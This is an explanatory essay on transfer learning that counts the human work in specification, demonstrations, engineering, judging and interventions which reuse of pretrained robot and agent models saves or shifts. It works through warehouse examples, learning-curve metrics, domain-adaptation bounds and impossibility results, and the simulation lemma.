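# Transfer learning and how much human work it can save when an agent meets a new task

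## What transfer learning is and which human work it might replace

Transfer learning is the part of machine learning in which a system uses what it learned on one task to learn or perform another. Most learning algorithms treat each task in isolation. In *Transfer Learning*, Torrey and Shavlik (2009) describe transfer as a source of information for the learner beyond the ordinary training data. Researchers call the task where the learning took place the *source* and the task where it is applied the *target*. They call it *negative transfer* when reuse gives a worse result than starting from scratch.

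People care about transfer learning largely because of the work they must do when a machine learns a new task from scratch. Somebody has to describe the task, record examples of it, run the training, check the outcome and be available when the machine gets stuck. Transfer can reduce the total work, but it may not reduce every part of it, and some of the work it seems to save is work that somebody did earlier or somewhere else.

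### An agent and its task

Suppose a robot arm in a warehouse has learned to pack goods into cardboard boxes, and the warehouse switches to plastic bags for some orders. The robot and its control software form an *agent*, a system that observes and acts. The bench, the goods and the boxes make up its *environment*. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing its next movement based on what the cameras show. A *reward* is a number that scores its behaviour, say 1 if the box closes with everything inside and 0 otherwise.

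At each time step t, the agent observes the state of the environment, sₜ, and its policy π picks an action, aₜ = π(sₜ). The environment returns a reward rₜ and a new state, and the agent uses both to adjust the policy before the next step. One attempt from start to finish is an *episode*. This way of learning is called *reinforcement learning*. The reward measures how well the agent did but doesn't identify the right action. The goal of training is to raise the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

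Much robot training today starts instead with a person steering the robot through the task by remote control (*teleoperation*). These sessions are recorded, and the policy learns to imitate the recordings, called *demonstrations*. Training may then use no reward, but someone still has to decide whether the robot packed the bag.

### Ways of carrying learning over

*Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) defines transfer learning as learning a policy for the target from two inputs, information from the source and information from the target. Ordinary learning is the special case with no source information. The hope behind transfer is that a lot of source information, which somebody has already gathered, lets the agent manage with little information from the target.

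Today the first input mostly comes from *pretraining*. A developer trains a model on a broad task, often one of no interest in itself, and then adapts the model to the task that matters. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) coined the term *foundation model* for a broadly trained model that can serve many later tasks. Developers usually adapt such a model by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples from the target. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers in the network that determine its behaviour. For the warehouse, it would mean recording a few hundred bag-packing demonstrations and training the model on them.

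In *in-context learning*, the examples go into the model's input, next to the case at hand, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) sorted such tests by the number of examples in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. A *zero-shot* test gives the model only an instruction in words, a *one-shot* test adds one example, and a *few-shot* test adds as many as fit in the input, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. Fine-tuning at that time took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot, so the instruction alone was enough for most of the few-shot score.

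"Zero-shot" has a second meaning. Zhu and colleagues use it for an agent that needs no training interactions with the target. Neither meaning implies that no human work was involved. For example, the robotics company Physical Intelligence asked its model π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which it had collected no teleoperated demonstrations. According to the company's *π0.7* (2026), the robot got partway on the instruction alone, after a few false starts, and did much better when a person coached it through the steps.

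In *test-time training*, the model's weights change while it is in use. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) introduced a method that builds a small exercise from each new input and updates the weights on it before making a prediction. The input itself supplies the exercise's answer, so this stage needs no human label. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) defines the idea more generally, as any training that sets up a potentially different learning problem for each test case. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from letting a model search or reason for longer by whether the model's state changes. Extra computation typically leaves the model unchanged after it answers, so a robot that plans for longer over one awkward bag is typically no better at handling the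 next.

Here, "without human retraining" means that no person collects data, labels examples or runs a training job for the new task. Ordinary fine-tuning does not meet this condition. In-context learning can meet it if the input contains only an instruction, or examples the agent gathered itself. Test-time training can meet it if the updates run automatically.

### Changed surroundings, new tasks, new bodies

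The word "new" covers several situations, which *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) helps distinguish by separating the environment from the task. The environment consists of the possible states, what the robot can observe of them, the actions it can take and the rule for how an action changes the state. The task consists of the starting situations, an instruction in words and a success function, which returns 1 or 0 for a whole run.

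Suppose first that the warehouse moves the packing bench under a skylight, or the supplier changes the colour of the boxes. The task, its instruction and its success rule stay the same, but the camera images no longer resemble those in training. Such a mismatch is called *distribution shift*. An earlier model from Physical Intelligence, π0.5, had to handle this when cleaning up kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data.

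Switching from boxes to bags gives the agent a new task in familiar surroundings. The bench, arm and cameras stay the same, but the instruction changes, and so does the success rule, since a bag has no lid to close. The air fryer example roughly fits here too.

The warehouse may also buy a different arm. The agent then has a new body, and movements its policy relied on may be impossible or have different effects. A software agent faces a similar change when it has to use a new interface, such as an accounting program with different menus. Physical Intelligence tested a change of body by having π0.7 fold laundry on a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no folding data. The model succeeded about as often as expert teleoperators did on their first try with those arms. The experts averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience, but they too were new to folding laundry with these arms.

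Real cases mix these kinds of novelty. Switching from boxes to bags changes the environment as well as the task, because bags crumple and the same push affects them differently. The distinction is still useful because each kind of novelty tends to require different human work. Changed surroundings may require no new instruction, a new task always requires someone to say what is wanted, and a new body usually requires an engineer first.

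### From letter recognition to foundation models

Psychologists were studying transfer in people by 1901. The first paper on transfer in neural networks seems to be one that Stevo Bozinovski and Ante Fulgosi published in 1976, on recognising letters drawn on a seven-by-five grid of dots. *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976* (Bozinovski, 2020) recounts the early experiments. The training procedure corrected the network only when it misidentified a letter, so the number of corrections shows how much teaching it needed. An untrained network needed twelve corrections to learn E, F and T, while one that had already learned A, B and T needed three. Earlier training could also slow learning. An untrained network learned A and B in two corrections, but one that had just learned E and F needed eight. In larger experiments from 1981, training first on one computer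 terminal's alphabet cut the trials needed to learn a second terminal's alphabet from 395 to 178, and a third's from 545 to 199. These were easy cases because most of the letters were identical across the terminals.

Transfer between reinforcement-learning tasks became an active research topic in the 2000s, helped by a programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, started in 2005. Taylor and Stone (2009) surveyed the results in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*. They wrote that an agent managing transfer by itself would have to choose a suitable source task, work out how the source and target are related, and carry the knowledge across. They found no method that could do all of this robustly. In every surveyed method that could transfer between tasks with different actions or state descriptions, a person had chosen the source task. In many of them, a person also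 specified which actions in one task corresponded to which in the other. Part of the credit for the faster learning therefore belongs to the people who matched the tasks.

Large pretrained models changed which work people had to do. Computer-vision researchers had long pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, but the cost of labelling limited how far that could go. Self-supervised learning avoided this limit by creating training exercises from raw data, for example by hiding a word in a sentence and having the model predict it. According to Bommasani and colleagues, starting from such a model became the norm in language processing after 2019. They also warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of the model it is built on, which gives people something extra to check. Robotics followed later with vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images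 and an instruction and output movements. π0.7 does several dexterous jobs without fine-tuning for each. Yet when Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside customers in October 2026, the service still involved uploading data and fine-tuning.

### Five jobs for people

In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues at Siemens (2026) adapted the pretrained model π0.5 to one job at a factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot had to pick a transparent bag, which held a manual and a cable, from a pile and tuck it into a carton next to the product.

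The first job for people is *specifying* what the task is and what counts as done. Here the bag and its contents had to lie below the top of the product so that the carton could close flat. The team also had to decide how the robot should do the task. Human packers shake the bag so that the parts sink to the bottom, but this movement was hard to teleoperate consistently and hard for the model to reproduce. The team instead had the robot lift the bag so that gravity would partly settle the parts.

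*Supplying examples or labels* took roughly 900 teleoperated episodes at a laboratory mock-up and then 2,535 episodes, about ten hours of recording, on the factory floor. *Engineering* covers everything needed to make the training and the robot work. The team printed special fingertips, added light panels and fixtures, worked hard to make the remote control smooth, and fine-tuned the model after each of three rounds of data collection.

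People did the *judging* at every stage. They reviewed every episode by hand and discarded just under 5%. They required 70% success before moving on to a harder round, and they wrote down what went wrong in each failure during the final unconstrained trials. In 65% of those failures, some of the bag's contents had ended up on top of the product.

The fifth job is *stepping in* while the agent works. The Siemens team had no arrangement for this and lists one among its proposed improvements. The final success rates were lower than the team had hoped. The study includes no run with an untrained network, so it doesn't show how much human work pretraining saved, only how much remained for a single, fairly narrow task.

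Stepping in is more visible at Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in American warehouses. In an account published by Physical Intelligence (2026), Ultra reports a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff taking over when the model has trouble. If that is a share of time, an eight-hour shift includes about 17 minutes of human control, not counting time spent on call. Ultra also uses the interventions as training data, so those minutes count both as stepping in and as supplying examples for the next model.

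Whether transfer removes the human work therefore depends on which of the five roles is meant. The air-fryer trial used no demonstrations but needed more detailed instructions. *HOST* (2026) reports a robot that acquires a skill in about 29 seconds from one human video, whereas collecting 50 demonstrations and fine-tuning on them takes four hours or more. Those figures cover the examples and the training, but not the checking afterwards.

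Even a careful count of human work can leave out a role. *Zetta-RSR* (2026), which describes a way of training robots partly in simulation, counts 32 person-hours for an initial 300 demonstrations and another six or seven, depending on the model, for one operator supervising four real robots. It counts no human labour for the five hours the simulation ran unattended, which seems right. But nobody logged the time people spent preparing and debugging the simulation, so the total of 38 or 39 person-hours omits an unknown amount of engineering work.

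## Counting the human work with and without transfer

### What the standard measures count

Researchers usually judge transfer by comparing two learning curves for the target task. One agent starts with knowledge from the source and the other starts from nothing, and each curve plots reward or success against the amount of training. Taylor and Stone describe five ways to compare the curves:

- *Jumpstart* is how much higher the transfer agent starts, before it trains on the target.
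- *Time to threshold* is the training an agent needs to reach a level that the experimenter picked beforehand.
- *Asymptotic performance* is the level at which the curve flattens out.
- *Total reward* is the area under the curve.
- The *transfer ratio* is the difference between the two areas divided by the area without transfer. Areas of 1,000 with transfer and 500 without give (1,000 − 500) / 500 = 1.

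These measures can disagree, and each has a weakness. Jumpstart doesn't measure how fast the agent learns afterwards. Final performance may settle too slowly to measure. Over a long run, a very slow learner that ends slightly higher can earn more total reward than a fast learner that ends slightly lower. Time to threshold depends on the threshold the experimenter chooses. The transfer ratio depends on the zero point of the reward. In the example, a bonus that added 500 to both areas would halve the ratio even if neither agent behaved differently. The term "transfer ratio" also has another meaning, since Zhu and colleagues use it for final performance with transfer divided by final performance without it.

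Most papers report only some of these measures. Müller-Brockhausen, Preuss and Plaat (2021), in *Procedural Content Generation*, reviewed 270 papers on transfer in reinforcement learning. They found that 146 reported a shorter time to threshold and 135 a jumpstart, but only 85 reported better final performance. The survey tracked four measures, leaving out the transfer ratio, and only 27 papers reported an improvement on all four.

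Researchers must also decide whether to count training on the source. Suppose an agent trains for 100 hours on the source and 20 on the target, but could have learned the target directly in 80. Transfer saved 60 hours if only the target training counts, but took 40 hours longer if both count. Taylor and Stone consider the first count reasonable for an autonomous agent that reuses what it already knows. They prefer the second when a person sets up a source task in order to teach the target, because the source training is then part of the work of teaching it. Most of the methods they surveyed relied on a person in this way and still left out the source training, which only five papers in their comparison counted.

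Both counts are in units of the agent's training, such as hours, steps or examples. Taylor and Stone use learning time as a proxy for how much data the agent needs. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measure data directly, as the amount a model of the same size would have needed from scratch to reach the same prediction error. Neither unit converts into people's time, because a million steps in a simulator may need no human attention, while fifty demonstrations can take an operator an afternoon.

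The learning curves leave out some human work. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, point out that standard methods assume the environment returns to its starting state after each attempt, typically every 100 to 1,000 steps. A simulator does this automatically. If a real robot is learning to close a door, somebody has to keep opening it, or build a device that does. A million steps would require between 1,000 and 10,000 resets. If each took a person ten seconds, that would add roughly 3 to 28 hours of work. The curves also leave out the time people spend choosing a source task, which they did by hand in 137 of the 270 papers in the Leiden survey by Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues.

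### An account in human hours

To see what transfer does to human work, one has to put human hours into the count. For a single task, the account might be

H = S + E + G + J + (I × m / 60) + C / N

Here S, E, G and J are the hours people spend on specification, examples, engineering and judging. I is the number of interventions during operation, and m is their average length in minutes. C is the one-off hours of human work spent on the source, and N is the number of tasks that share the source.

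Suppose training a warehouse robot from scratch takes 40 human hours per task, and adapting a pretrained one takes 2.

| Human hours to set up one task (invented) | From scratch | With transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 1 |
| Examples | 24 | 0 |
| Engineering | 12 | 0.5 |
| Judging | 3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 40 | 2 |

People spent 10,000 hours on the source model, mostly recording demonstrations. For N tasks, training from scratch takes 40N hours of human work, and transfer takes 10,000 + 2N. Transfer takes less work once 38N exceeds 10,000, which happens at the 264th task. A company with only 50 tasks would spend 202 hours on each, about five times as many as training from scratch takes. With 10,000 tasks, it would spend 3 hours on each. A single warehouse would probably never save as many hours as the source model took to build, but a developer who supplies hundreds of warehouses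 could.

If the adapted robot then does one task 1,000 times and 5% of the runs need a person for three minutes, the 50 interventions take 2.5 hours, which is more than the whole set-up. Cutting the intervention rate to 1% would save two hours, as much as eliminating the set-up.

The effect of these interventions on the break-even point depends on whether a robot trained from scratch would have needed the same help. If it would have, the interventions cancel out and transfer still saves work overall from the 264th task. If it would have needed none, transfer saves 35.5 hours per task instead of 38, and the break-even point moves to the 282nd task. In that case the saving also keeps shrinking with use, because the interventions add up. After 15,200 runs they total 38 hours, which cancels everything that transfer saved on the set-up.

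So a set-up time of two hours, or even zero, is a poor measure of the total human work. Other people may have done the work earlier, when they recorded the pretraining data, or may do it later, when they watch the robot work.

### Where the hours go missing

Human work is harder to count in real projects, partly because the length of a recording is a poor guide to the work behind it. *Zetta-RSR* reports a set of 600 demonstrations that lasts 24 hours, but two operators spent four eight-hour days making it, or 64 person-hours including preparation, resets and breaks. *Traj2Action* (2025) reports 301 minutes of recording for 1,003 robot demonstrations and another 278 minutes of resetting the scene.

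Failed attempts can widen the gap much further. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), an operator in virtual reality made 230 attempts over 35 minutes to get ten acceptable demonstrations, none longer than five seconds. The number of people also matters. *EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026) needed one person to steer the robot and another to reset it and the scene, so each hour of clock time took two hours of labour.

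Comparisons of human work can easily omit engineering that both methods need. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) describes generating robot training data from one video of a person doing the task. This takes about a minute of human time, compared with two hours to teleoperate 150 demonstrations, a ratio of 1 to 120. Both methods also need the same 30-minute robot set-up, which the comparison omits. If a person does that set-up, the totals become 31 and 150 minutes, a ratio of about 1 to 5. The video method still saves about two hours per task, but the original ratio overstates the share of human work it removes.

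Reviewing a model's work can use up most of the time it saves. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on office tasks from 44 occupations and modelled an expert who asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the task alone if the draft isn't good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reworks the numbers. An expert takes 404 minutes to do an average task and 109 to review a draft, while GPT-5, OpenAI's model at the time, takes about 4.5 to write one. If 39% of drafts are good enough, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times faster than working without the model, although OpenAI's announcement had said the models were roughly 100 times faster than experts. Models have improved a lot since, so experts would now presumably accept more drafts. But even if every draft were perfect, reviewing them all would limit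 the speedup to about 3.6 times.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure for interventions called *return on human effort*, which is the total reward of a fleet of robots divided by the time people spend helping them, adjusted for the numbers of robots and people. In simulations with 100 robots, the paper's rule for deciding which robots get help raised this measure up to 8.8-fold compared with other rules. It is one of the few measures that include people's time. However, it counts only the time people spend after the fleet starts operating, so giving many demonstrations beforehand could improve the score without that time being counted.

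*Zetta-RSR* counts all the time its operator spent supervising, including idle time when no robot needed help. This seems the better convention, because someone on call usually can't do much else. The 2.5 hours in the invented example include only the interventions, so they are a minimum.

The share of the source work to count is the hardest entry to fill in, because it depends on what transfer is compared with. *HOST* reports that its model acquires a skill in 29 seconds, 507 times faster than the quickest fine-tuned alternative. Before that, the model had trained on 193,462 robot trajectories and 5,847 videos of people. The fine-tuned alternatives had trained on the same trajectories, so only the videos count as extra work in that comparison. If the comparison is with a robot that learns each task from scratch, the whole collection counts. Nobody published how many hours it took to collect,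 but at the 35 seconds per demonstration that *Traj2Action* measured, including resets, the robot trajectories would have taken nearly 1,900 hours.

The factor of 507 isn't a ratio of human hours, because the time for the alternative includes fine-tuning, which the computer does.

### Removed or only moved

Transfer *removes* human work if the total falls, counting every role and the work done on the source, and the results are at least as good. It *moves* some or all of the work if one entry in the count falls while another rises, or if the hours pass to somebody the count leaves out.

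The condition about results matters because data that takes less labour to collect is often worse. In *EgoHumanoid-V2*, collecting 100 demonstrations by a person took 31% less labour than collecting 50 on the robot. The robot scored 48% at closing a laptop after training on the person's demonstrations, and 63% after training on those collected on the robot. Whether the reduced labour counts as a saving depends on how serious the extra failures are.

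Lijo shows how to calculate this, using an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because the language model GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who had the model and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7, but only 60.0% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without it. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 0.245 extra errors per task gives about 47 minutes saved per extra error. The model reduced the total work only if somebody could catch and correct a wrong answer in less time than that, and otherwise the consultants' work passed to whoever found the mistake.

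*Zetta-RSR* comes closer to a real reduction. With the pretrained model π0.5, it reached 82.8% success on five tasks after about 38 person-hours, while 64 person-hours of demonstrations alone reached 68.4%. But if the unlogged work on the simulation took more than 26 hours, the method took more human time on these five tasks than demonstrations alone. That would not be surprising for a new system, though later tasks might reuse much of the simulation work. The abstract also reports six hours of human effort for data "equivalent to 48 hours of human data collection". The 48 hours measure the volume of data, half of it simulated, not the time people would otherwise have worked.

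Anyone who claims that an agent took on a new task with no human retraining could make the claim checkable by stating:

- how the target differed from the source, and how many target tasks the team tried, including any it gave up on
- whether anyone recorded, labelled or selected data for the new task or started a training job, and how often someone reworded the instruction after watching the agent fail
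- the person-hours in each role, with resets, rejected attempts and waiting time included
- the human cost of the source as far as anyone knows it, and the number of tasks that share it
- the success rate, who or what judged it and on how many runs, with the same figures for the alternative
- how many runs the agent did in operation, how many needed a person and for how long, and how many hours someone was on call
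- which hours nobody logged.

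## Working out how the new task differs from the old one

Changes in an agent's surroundings, task or body require different kinds of human work, but an operator may notice only that the success rate has dropped. It is therefore useful to find the cause before recording anything new. More footage of the bench may help if a new skylight has changed the lighting, but not if a customer now wants the manual on top of the product instead of next to it.

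### Where the change lies

An engineer can check four things, roughly in the order of the table. Reading a specification and asking the customer usually take less work than collecting images or running trials.

| What changed | Warehouse example | What stays valid | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations or actions | A different arm | The goal and the order of the steps | A match between old and new sensors and controls |
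| Correct answers or rewards | The manual must now go on top | How to recognise and move the goods | A statement of the new goal, or labelled examples |
| Inputs | A skylight | The right answer for each situation | Unlabelled images, if old and new overlap enough |
| Dynamics | Bags that crumple | The goal and how to recognise the goods | Trials of its actions |

A policy that expects three camera images and controls seven joints cannot run on an arm with two cameras and six joints, and a software agent may fail when a terminal's commands have new names. A person or a program has to match the old controls to the new ones, and in the methods that Taylor and Stone surveyed, people often did this. Much of the theory leaves this case out. For example, *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning* (Alam, Naghizadeh and Hoelzle, 2023) assumes that the source and target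 have the same states and actions, so only the rewards and the dynamics can differ.

Researchers call a change in the correct answers *concept shift*. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as a change in p(y|x), the probability of answer y given input x. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the equivalent is a new reward function. The images the agent sees may be exactly the same as before, so it can't discover the new goal by looking at them. People also often leave part of a goal unclear when they state it.

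In *covariate shift*, as in the skylight example, the inputs change but p(y|x) does not. In *label shift*, the proportions of the answers change, but each kind of item looks the same as before. Suppose 1% of goods arrive damaged, and a certain shadow appears ten times as often on damaged items as on intact ones. An item with the shadow then has about a 9% chance of being damaged. If 10% of a new supplier's goods are damaged, the chance rises to about 53%, and the robot should probably set the item aside. The robot only needs to learn the new proportion, because damage still looks the same.

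A photograph of a bag doesn't show how it will crumple, so finding a change in the dynamics takes some trials. Alam and colleagues propose a way to tell such a change from a change in the rewards. An agent acts at random in both tasks and records every state, action, reward and next state. Two neural networks train on the source recordings, one to predict the next state and the other to predict the reward. The researchers then test both networks on the target recordings. Large errors in the predicted states suggest that the dynamics have changed, and large errors in the predicted rewards suggest that the goal has.

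They tried this on simulated robots. The error in the dynamics grew roughly in proportion to the damping they added to a running robot's joints, and the error in the rewards was largest when the robot had to run in the opposite direction. Similarity also affected transfer. Fine-tuning the source policy worked best on one target close to the source, but did worse than training from scratch on three others. The check needs no human labels if the environment supplies rewards automatically. Its weakness is that it relies on random behaviour. A robot moving at random will probably never close a bag, in which case its recordings will contain nothing about closing bags.

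Once some labelled target data exist, an engineer can also test how much of a network has to change. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) reports such tests on networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. Adjusting only the normalisation and output layers, 0.05% of the weights, worked no better than training from scratch, so the shift involved more than the scale of the outputs. Freezing the network and adding modules with 5% more parameters gave an error of 0.0412 on a target with changed geometry, close to the 0.0387 from fine-tuning everything. Most of what the network had learned was apparently still usable but had to be combined differently.

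### A bound on the target error

The best-known theoretical result on transfer limits how much worse a rule can do in the target than in the source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for *classifiers*, rules that give each input one of two answers. Let H be the set of rules the learner can choose from and h the rule it has chosen. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow,

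target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

The *divergence* d uses the rules in H to measure how much the source and target inputs differ. Any two rules disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair of rules. If two rules disagree on 5% of the source inputs and 15% of the target inputs, and no pair has a larger gap, then ½d is 10%.

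The last term, λ (lambda), is the error of the best single rule for both domains. It is the lowest total that any rule in H gets when its error rates in the source and the target are added together.

Suppose a robot's damage detector is wrong on 2% of the images from the old warehouse, and half the divergence between the warehouses is 10%. The best compromise rule is wrong on 0.4% of images in the old warehouse and 0.6% in the new one, so λ is 1%. The detector's error in the new warehouse is then at most 2% + 10% + 1% = 13%, and it may be much lower.

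To prove the bound, let h* be the best compromise rule. Whenever h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the rules disagree in the target. That rate is at most ½d higher than in the source. In the source, the rules can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate no higher than the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus ½d, plus the source and target errors of h*, which sum to λ.

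A developer can measure the source error with labelled source examples, which usually exist already. To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell unlabelled source inputs from unlabelled target inputs. If the classifier does no better than chance, the estimated divergence is zero. This procedure gives a lower estimate of d, so it can reveal a difference but can't prove that there is none.

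λ is the real difficulty, because it includes an error rate in the target, and nobody can estimate that without labelled target examples. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough of those to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier in the first place. In the warehouse example, the same source error and the same unlabelled images are compatible with a λ of 40%, which would raise the ceiling from 13% to 52%. Unlabelled data alone therefore cannot certify that transfer will work.

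People often assume that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues did so when they trained classifiers to recognise positive and negative product reviews on Amazon, with clothing as the target. The assumption was plausible because words of praise are much the same for all products. Even so, the estimated distance from book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews was alone well above 50%, so the bound was too loose to give a useful estimate of the error. It was still a reasonable guide to how the sources compared, because those with a larger estimated distance did transfer worse.

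The same theory gives a rough estimate of how much labelling a source can replace. For a distance and model size close to those in the review experiments, it implies that a learner with more than about 3,130 labelled target reviews does best to ignore the source. If the bound is a good guide, no amount of source data could have replaced more than about that many target labels in that case.

More recent theory has tightened the bound without removing λ. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the source error from the bound by changing the learner's goal. Instead of minimising its source error, the learner looks for a rule whose disagreement with each candidate in H, measured on the target inputs, is at most slightly larger than that candidate's source error. If the divergence term stayed at 10% in the warehouse example, the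 ceiling would fall from 13% to about 11%.

Stavropoulos also considers learners that may refuse to transfer. Given labelled source data and unlabelled target data, such a learner must either reject the target or return a rule with a guaranteed limit on its error. It can't reject when the source and target inputs have the same distribution. This seems a sensible design for a robot that can ask a person for help. But the limit still includes λ, so the error may be high even when the learner accepts the target.

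### When no method can succeed

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no general method can do without labelled target data. The paper considered three assumptions: a small divergence, a small λ, and covariate shift, meaning that the same input has the same correct answer in both domains. A small divergence and a small λ are enough together, as the bound shows, but covariate shift cannot replace either of them. If only one of the two is assumed alongside covariate shift, then however much labelled source data and unlabelled target data a learning method receives, there is some task on which its error is at least 50% with a probability of at least one half.

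The construction for a small divergence resembles a street with odd and even house numbers. The source contains only odd numbers, for which the correct answer is always 0, and the target contains only even numbers. Rules that split the street at a single point can barely separate the two sets, so the divergence is tiny. But the correct answer could be 0 for all the even numbers or 1 for all of them. Both possibilities satisfy covariate shift, because no house number occurs in both sets. The learner receives the same data either way, so its error rates under the two possibilities add up to 100%, and at least one must be 50% or more.

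A common remedy for covariate shift is *reweighting*, which gives more weight to the source examples that most resemble the target, but it can also go badly wrong. In an example from the impossibility paper, adapted here to parcel weights, a machine accepts every parcel below some weight limit and rejects the rest. The source parcels' weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1 kg, and the machine should reject those between 0.7 and 0.9 kg and accept all others. No single limit achieves this, but the best one, 0.7 kg, wrongly rejects only the heaviest tenth.

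The target contains only parcels between 0.9 and 1 kg. Reweighting gives more weight to source parcels in that range, which are all acceptable, and so raises the limit to 1 kg. This reduces the error from 100% to 0% if the target parcels are acceptable too, but increases it from 0% to 100% if the new customer wants such heavy parcels rejected. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are identical in the two cases, but a person could find out which case applies by labelling one target parcel.

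Another approach is to use a neural network to turn the inputs into *features* that have the same distribution in the source and the target. A rule that works on the source features should then also work on the target features. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a case where this approach makes an easy problem impossible. The source inputs run from −1 to 0, and the correct answer is 1 above −0.5. The target inputs run from 1 to 2, and the correct answer is 1 below 1.5. A rule that answers 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ is zero.

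If the network now adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets run from 0 to 1 and match exactly. But the correct answer is then 1 in the upper half for the source and 1 in the lower half for the target. Any answer a rule gives at a point is wrong in one of the two domains, so its error rates add up to 100%. A rule with no source error gets every target input wrong. Matching the features has raised λ from 0 to 1, and the unlabelled data contain no sign of this change.

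Matched features also cause trouble when the proportions of the answers differ. Zhao and colleagues proved that

source error + target error ≥ ½(d_Y − d_Z)²,

where d_Y is the distance between the proportions of the answers in the two domains, d_Z is the distance between the features, and d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 to 1. If 50% of source items and 90% of target items belong to one class, d_Y is about 0.38. With perfectly matched features, the two error rates then add up to at least 7%.

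The researchers saw a similar effect in real data when they transferred digit recognition between three collections of images with different proportions of each digit. Matching the features raised accuracy on the target within ten iterations, but target accuracy then gradually fell while accuracy on the source kept improving. Someone without target labels would have had no obvious way to know when to stop.

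### Small errors in the dynamics add up

Because an agent's actions affect which situations it meets next, a small difference in the dynamics can do damage at every later step. The *simulation lemma*, which goes back to Kearns and Singh, gives an upper bound on that damage. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the original bound and derived a tighter one.

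Suppose the same policy runs in two environments, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and a discount γ. The largest possible total reward is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Let ε_R be the largest difference between the environments in the reward for one step. Let ε_T be the largest total difference in next-state probabilities for any state and action, found by adding the absolute differences over all next states. If 1% of the probability moves from one next state to another, ε_T is 0.02, because one probability falls by 0.01 and another rises by 0.01.

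Let D be the largest possible difference between the policy's total rewards in the two environments. It has three parts. The reward at the current step differs by at most ε_R. With probability of at most ε_T/2, the agent ends up in a different next state. In the worst case it loses a state worth 1/(1 − γ) and gets one worth nothing, which costs γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) after discounting. From the next state onwards, the same difference can arise again, which adds at most γD. So

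D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γD,

and solving for D gives the original simulation lemma:

D ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

The bound multiplies an error in the rewards by 1/(1 − γ), and an error in the dynamics by roughly half the square of that. If γ = 0.99, the rewards are identical and 1% of the probability moves, the bound is 0.99 × 0.02/(2 × 0.0001) = 99 out of a possible 100. If "a 1% difference" instead means ε_T = 0.01, the bound is 49.5.

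The original lemma is too pessimistic because the same piece of probability can go astray again and again in the calculation. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the probability is still in the same place in both environments. After t steps this is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which leads to

D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

When 1% of the probability moves, the limit is now 49.7, and when ε_T = 0.01 it is 33.1. No better general bound exists, because a simple example reaches this one exactly. A robot earns 1 at every step while it holds a bag and nothing after dropping it. It never drops the bag in the source, but in the target it has a 1% chance of dropping it at each step and can't pick it up again. Its expected total reward therefore falls by 49.7, from 100 to 50.3.

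The loss in this example is large because the task is long and the mistake is permanent. With a discount of 0.9, the same 1% chance would reduce the total by at most 8%, not by half. If the robot lost only one step's reward and then had the bag again, the total would fall from 100 to about 99. Making mistakes recoverable, say with a tray that catches dropped bags, may therefore help more than making the dynamics match more closely.

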